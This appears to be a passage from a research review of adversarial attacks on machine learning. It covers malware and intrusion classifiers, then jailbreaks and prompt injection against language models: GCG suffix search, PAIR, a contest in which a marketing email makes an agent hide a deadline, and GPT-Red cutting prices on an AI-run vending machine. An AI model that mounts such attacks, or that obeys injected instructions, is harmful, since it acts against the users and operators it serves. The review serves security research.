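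Magika's operator had limited options for defence. Retraining the model from a different random starting point cut the success rate of 10-byte attacks from 90% to 35%, but attackers could recover most of the loss by training several substitute models and finding changes that fooled all of them at once. Adversarial training against 15-byte changes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%.

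Google instead deployed a version of Magika that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them, using one round of AES encryption, which adds less than a microsecond per file. Nasr and colleagues attacked it using 512 substitute models trained under other keys, and their attack succeeded only 20% of the time when it changed 50 bytes. Kerckhoffs' principle permits a small secret like this key, although changing the key means retraining the network.

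Nasr and colleagues, who include Carlini, agree with Gilmer and colleagues that malware authors have no particular reason to keep their changes small. Nasr and colleagues count changed bytes only to measure difficulty and compare defences. Most common file formats allow more than 1,000 free bytes near the start of the file. The defended model can still fail when an attacker changes many bytes, even at random. An attacker who can query the model directly does better than one who relies on substitute models.

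The Gmail study therefore supports Gilmer and colleagues' view on the size of the change but is an exception to their view on method. Gradients were a practical way to attack this system because its operator had published the model. However, the attackers were researchers, and the study contains no evidence that criminals had found the same method.

### Network intrusion detection

Systems that monitor a company's network for intruders are much less accessible. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue that gradient attacks on these systems are impractical because outsiders can neither see the model nor query it. The measurements that the model uses also depend on one another and on network protocols, so an attacker can't adjust each one freely. They consider blind changes to the traffic, made without knowledge of the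 model, more practical. Their earlier paper, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), adds that attacks are especially impractical against models that keep changing.

Their argument about access is plausible, but they add no new observations of intruders. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there are no known gradient attacks.

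elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations against white-box attackers who could alter the model's inputs directly, within a limit ε. They did not test the blind attacks they call practical. A network with one hidden layer and 30 input features resisted the white-box attacks better than deeper, adversarially trained networks. They attribute part of the benefit to hidden gradients, so an adaptive attack might remove that part.

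### Uncounted attacks and falling costs

A successful attack may leave no trace, and a company that notices one may have good reasons to keep quiet. Public lists of attacks also over-represent those that researchers wanted to publish. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) tried to address these gaps by asking practitioners about incidents that the media had not covered. It concludes that attacks on machine learning are less common than other security incidents, but practitioners could report only the attacks they had noticed.

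The evidence also reflects how attackers behave when attacks have particular costs, and those costs could change. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their conventional security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. AI agents, which have already broken published defences and designed new attack algorithms in laboratory tests, could make this happen sooner. If agents can also build tools that produce varied attacks, they will reduce the cost that Berlin considered the main obstacle.

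But agents also make it easier to fake login pages, vary logos and rewrite spam. Attackers will switch to computed perturbations only if these become easier relative to the other methods, or if defenders block those methods. The laboratory results show that attackers need less expertise than before, but not which method they will choose.

### What researchers test

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined how well research matches practice. They found that 88 of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them.

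| Share of the 88 papers | Practice |
|---|---|
| 89% | Considered only deep learning |
| 63% | Used image data |
| 5% | Used malware, phishing or network intrusion data |
| 20% | Experimented on a real machine learning system |
| 27% | Did not mention economics at all |

The 20% figure is the closest estimate of the share of papers that matched practice, though an experiment on a real system can still assume an unrealistic attacker. Only three papers gave a cost in dollars, and none of those costs included human labour.

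Apruzzese and colleagues did not count how many papers used the standard rules or stated a threat model, so their figures cannot show directly whether researchers followed Gilmer and colleagues' advice. They did find some threat models hard to interpret. Some papers used "white-box" for an attacker who has the training data, and others used it for one who does not. One paper described an attacker with "no access to the target model" and, in the same sentence, gave that attacker access to it through a public interface.

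They also found some progress, in that more of the attack papers limited what the attacker knows or how many queries they may send, and some studied attacks on other parts of the system. In one, researchers projected flat images of people onto the road, and real self-driving cars stopped for them. The cars had correctly followed a policy of stopping for anything shaped like a person, so the attack did not need a small perturbation.

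Outside security conferences, the standard rules remained common. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) reports that most research still judged a network by its accuracy on modified test images, and that it was unclear how this applied to deployed systems. Even elShehaby and Matrawy, who consider white-box attackers unrealistic in their field, describe gradient attacks as the "de facto benchmark" and use them. Part of the reason is that anyone can download an image collection and a model, but few researchers outside a company like Google can test a whole production system. Raff and colleagues know of no ready-made benchmark for studying one.

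## What happens in language models, where inputs have no size limit

The right label for a picture depends on what it shows. If an attacker swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the answer is correct, so researchers limit δ to make sure the altered picture still shows a cat. Developers of language models forbid some outputs whatever the input. Instructions for building a bomb count as a failure whether the user asked for them directly, wrapped the request in a story or typed a page of nonsense. Because the attacker has no original input to stay close to, there is no distance to limit.

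Under the standard rules, the attacker needs f(x + δ) ≠ y with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. For a jailbreak, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, give a condition that amounts to

J(M(x̃), r) = 1,

where r is the forbidden request, x̃ is whatever the attacker types, M(x̃) is the model's answer, and J is a judge that outputs 1 if the answer is unsafe. The limit on δ has gone, and so has the known label y. Whether an attack succeeded now depends on J.

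### Two attackers and what each must preserve

Jailbreaks and prompt injections belong in different places in Gilmer and colleagues' game.

| Part of the game | A user seeking prohibited content | Hidden instructions in a document |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | An outsider who controls part of an email, file or web page |
| Opponent | The model's developer | The user whose agent reads the document |
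| Goal | An answer that the developer forbids | An action that the user doesn't want, such as sending out private data |
| Starting point | None | None for the inserted text, but the attacker can't change the rest |
| Action space | Unconstrained | Content-constrained: any text that fits the space and does the job |
| What must be preserved | The usefulness of the answer | A normal-looking reply to the user, and sometimes the user's own task |

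The jailbreaker is like the thief with a stolen phone, since nobody else needs to see the input. But the jailbreaker's goal rules out some inputs. A user who pastes in a forbidden text and asks for a translation learns nothing new, so Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) reject such prompts when they score jailbreaks in *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper on automated attacks.

When an attacker hides instructions in a document that an agent processes, the victim may never open the document but does read the agent's reply. The attacker therefore has to keep the reply from revealing the attack. Gilmer and colleagues' question about who sees the input does not cover this.

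Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, made this concealment part of the rules of a public contest. In one of its 41 scenarios, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In 39 scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and in 34 a language model judged the reply, including whether it revealed the attack.

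The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates average over skilled and unskilled attackers, so they are a poor guide to the worst case. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once at a rate of 0.5%, and would almost certainly succeed at 8.5%.

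Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers often know less, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. But more skilled attackers could have done better.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026), a position paper presented at the ICML conference, argues that the move to large language models (LLMs) made an already slow field worse. Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had broken dozens of image defences, co-wrote it. Researchers had not solved even the L_p problem after a decade, and the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

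Attacks on language models are harder to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning and researchers have not agreed which inputs count as valid attacks. The rules sometimes also let the attacker change the model itself. Someone who downloads a language model and trains away its refusals gains a model that will answer requests the original would have refused. The same rule would make little sense for an image classifier, since the attacker could simply retrain it to be wrong.

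Adversarial problems are harder to solve in language models because Carlini and Wagner's kind of search no longer works well. It relies on changing pixels by small amounts, but text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can only be replaced whole. Attackers also can't compute a gradient for harm, so they optimise a substitute. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to a request and keeps replacing them to make the answer more likely to open agreeably. Rando and colleagues consider such searches extremely inefficient and close to random search. They report that people still found better attacks by using role-play, persuasion or long conversations. Defence is harder too, because adversarial training needs a strong automatic attack to train against, and a robustness certificate needs a bounded set of inputs.

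Evaluation is harder partly because companies update their models without announcing it, which makes results impossible to repeat. Testers also have to measure usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks, because a model that refused everything would be perfectly safe but useless.

Athalye and colleagues count an attack that fails even with no limit on the change as one warning sign of a faulty test. This sign is no longer reliable either, because automated attacks on language models often fail in this way. Such a failure can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

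### When the judge is wrong

Researchers usually use another language model as J. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four such judges on answers from four models under five attacks. People labelled 6,642 answers that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges did only slightly better than chance.

The sample leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges' accuracy over all answers would be much higher. But mistakes matter most on answers like those in the sample, because a reported success is by definition an answer that some judge flagged.

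False alarms inflate an attack's success rate even more when the attack collects many answers and needs only one to be flagged as harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. An attack that produces 500 harmless answers has about a 99% chance of being scored as a success. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

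*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request. It also offers a set of 41 requests on which the judges were right 70% of the time, though this is probably optimistic because the researchers picked the requests on which the judges had done best. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues avoided the problem of unreliable judges by checking all their successful attacks by hand, but few teams could do that for every experiment.

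### Security or science

Rando and colleagues also discuss a more optimistic reading of the same facts, in which the problems look messier because researchers have finally begun to tackle real security. On this view, researchers always knew that L_p limits were a simplification. They could have invented similar limits for language models, such as a prefix of fixed length, but mostly chose not to.

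Rando and colleagues don't really refute this. Instead, they propose that researchers state whether each paper serves security or science, and that reviewers judge it accordingly. A security paper may show that an attack works even if nobody can define the harm precisely, provided the danger is clear and immediate. A scientific paper should address a formal problem that is narrow enough for others to measure progress and build on the results.

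Gilmer and colleagues asked for much the same thing in 2018, because papers then claimed a security purpose for rules that no known attacker followed. Papers on language models often have the opposite fault. They describe a believable attacker but have no reliable way to tell whether a defence has improved.

Rando and colleagues add that if researchers can't make progress on carefully limited formal problems, they have little hope of solving broader ones. That doesn't always follow, because a company can stop an agent from emailing private data by denying it permission to send email, even if the model is easy to fool.

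Realism and measurement also conflict less for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. Attackers can write almost anything in both cases, but a program can check whether a prompt injection made an agent send an email or delete a file. Rando and colleagues accept this, but point out that realistic test environments for agents are expensive to build and that many studies still rely on judges.

### The case for simpler objectives

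Rando and colleagues had released an early version of their argument in 2025. At about the same time, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, independently reached a similar diagnosis and said more about the remedy. They describe an attacker's capability in three parts:

- **Knowledge** runs from white-box, through grey-box and black-box, to no-box, where the attacker can neither inspect the model nor query it.
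- **Constraints** limit the input, typically through d(x, x′) ≤ ε for some distance d. They can reflect practical limits on the attacker, or they can keep the test informative, since an attacker with no limits can usually get past any defence.
- **Effort** covers the computation and complexity that an attack or a defence requires.

Gilmer and colleagues wanted constraints to serve both purposes at once. Schwinn and colleagues accept that some papers will provide only an informative test, as long as other research covers the whole problem.

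They suggest testing one kind of harm at a time, starting with those that are easy to recognise. Software can detect a slur far more reliably than it can detect dangerous advice. They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the user enters a secret phrase. The tester can check for the key automatically and knows that at least one input works, so if an attack finds none, the attack has failed. This restores the check that researchers lost when they moved from images to text.

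Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that progress on such tasks may not carry over to real threats. Simple rewordings of forbidden requests got past most leading models in 2024, and people rather than optimisation programs discovered this. Real attackers also have to get past input filters, output filters and account monitoring, which a hidden-key test doesn't include.

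Later results give the proposal some support. The agents in *Claudini* developed attack algorithms by trying to make small models output ten random tokens, a task with no harmful content. The algorithms could add only 15 tokens and use a fixed amount of computation. The best one then succeeded in 100% of prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist them, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. But success meant making the model print one fixed word, which is closer to the original exercise than to stealing a user's data.

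Wallace and colleagues also use tasks much like the hidden-key task. In one, the developer instructs a model never to reveal a PIN, and a program checks whether the model reveals it.

### Limits on fluency

Boreiko and colleagues looked for a limit that could do for text what the L_p norm does for images. Theirs concerns how ordinary the text is. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens, and used the counts to estimate the probability P of each token given the one before it. For any eight tokens in a row, they calculate the perplexity,

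(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7),

which is high when the pairs are rare. An attack is valid only if every such stretch scores below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text meets.

Suppose six of the seven pairs have a probability of 1 in 100 and the seventh has a probability of 1 in a billion. The perplexity is (10²¹)^(1/7) = 1,000, so the text passes. If all seven have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity is 100,000 and the text fails. The limit therefore allows an odd word but rules out a run of gibberish.

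Attacks adapted to the limit were only slightly less successful. Across ten models, the strongest attack's average success rate fell from 89% to 82%, and GCG's fell from 28% to 24%. The strongest attack combines random search with a human-written template, so its success cannot be credited to automated search alone.

The limit is easy to compute and the same for every model, but it doesn't match the constraints on a jailbreaker, whose prompt has to read naturally only if the developer has installed a filter that blocks strange text. A persuasive jailbreak written in ordinary English is within the limit anyway.

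### Limits on cost

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure how much computation an attacker needs. This follows the older security idea of a work factor, the effort required to break a system. They estimate that running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL arithmetic operations, and that computing a gradient adds about twice that many. They add up the operations until half of the attacks have succeeded. The table shows the results for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, in trillions of operations.

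| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Success on the larger model within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 73% |
| Another language model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 15.5 | 38.9 | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 94% |

PAIR and the templates succeed about equally often against the larger model, but PAIR uses 70% more compute, which a success rate alone doesn't show. GCG needs twenty times as much compute against the larger model as against the smaller one, mostly because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters and each step therefore takes about 14 times as much compute. The increase doesn't mean that the larger model is twenty times as robust.

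The measure also leaves out the work of the people who invented the templates, just as query counts did in the phishing competition. It depends on a fairly small language model as the judge. It also stops after ten steps, whereas GCG's inventors ran GCG for 500. "Never reached 50%" therefore means only "did not reach 50% within ten steps".

Results from different teams remain hard to compare. The PAIR attack succeeded 13% of the time on average when Boreiko and colleagues tested it, and at least 42% of the time on every model that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested. The two teams used different target models, attacking models and instructions to the target, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the gap.

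Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender should aim to make attacks take more resources than they are worth, rather than make them impossible. Nasr and colleagues, who deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, say that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day is far less secure than good encryption. Both positions are reasonable, but the attacks measured so far need so little computing power that hardly anyone would be deterred. GCG, the most demanding of the three attacks, took Ehghaghi and colleagues between one and three minutes per request on a single processor.

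### Whether people still beat machines

Rando and colleagues base their claim that people find better attacks than automated search on 2024 work by Li and colleagues. The claim still held in October 2025, at least for groups of people. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search, a single program, succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time.

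By July 2026 the claim was out of date for at least one kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red, a language model that attacks other language models, against several defenders that were learning at the same time. Its rules are fairly realistic. It may change one tool result or a few unprotected files, and it has a limited number of queries. Programs and language models check that the attack fits the space available, and an attack that breaks the rules receives no reward. However, GPT-Red often sees the probability the defender assigned to each token, which few real attackers can see.

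Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest and replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that models wrote against GPT-5.1. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without querying the defender. GPT-Red did substantially better than both. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

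The comparison with people covers only prompt injection, where the goal is known in advance and success is fairly easy to check. Wallace and colleagues say that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red did not explore. An automated attacker learns from its score, so it should do best where scoring is reliable, and the case for human experts is stronger for jailbreaks. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's attack, GPT-Red needs no gradients from its target. It writes messages and revises them based on the defender's responses, much as a person would.

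OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's attacks then succeeded against that model less than 4% of the time in the contest scenarios, and GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks collected in the contest. Rando and colleagues had warned that newer models may be harder to attack on average without being secure in the worst case, and neither result rules this out. The human attacks were a fixed set written for older models. GPT-Red could adapt its messages to GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's earlier attacks, so the defender had partly adapted to the attacker. A new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.
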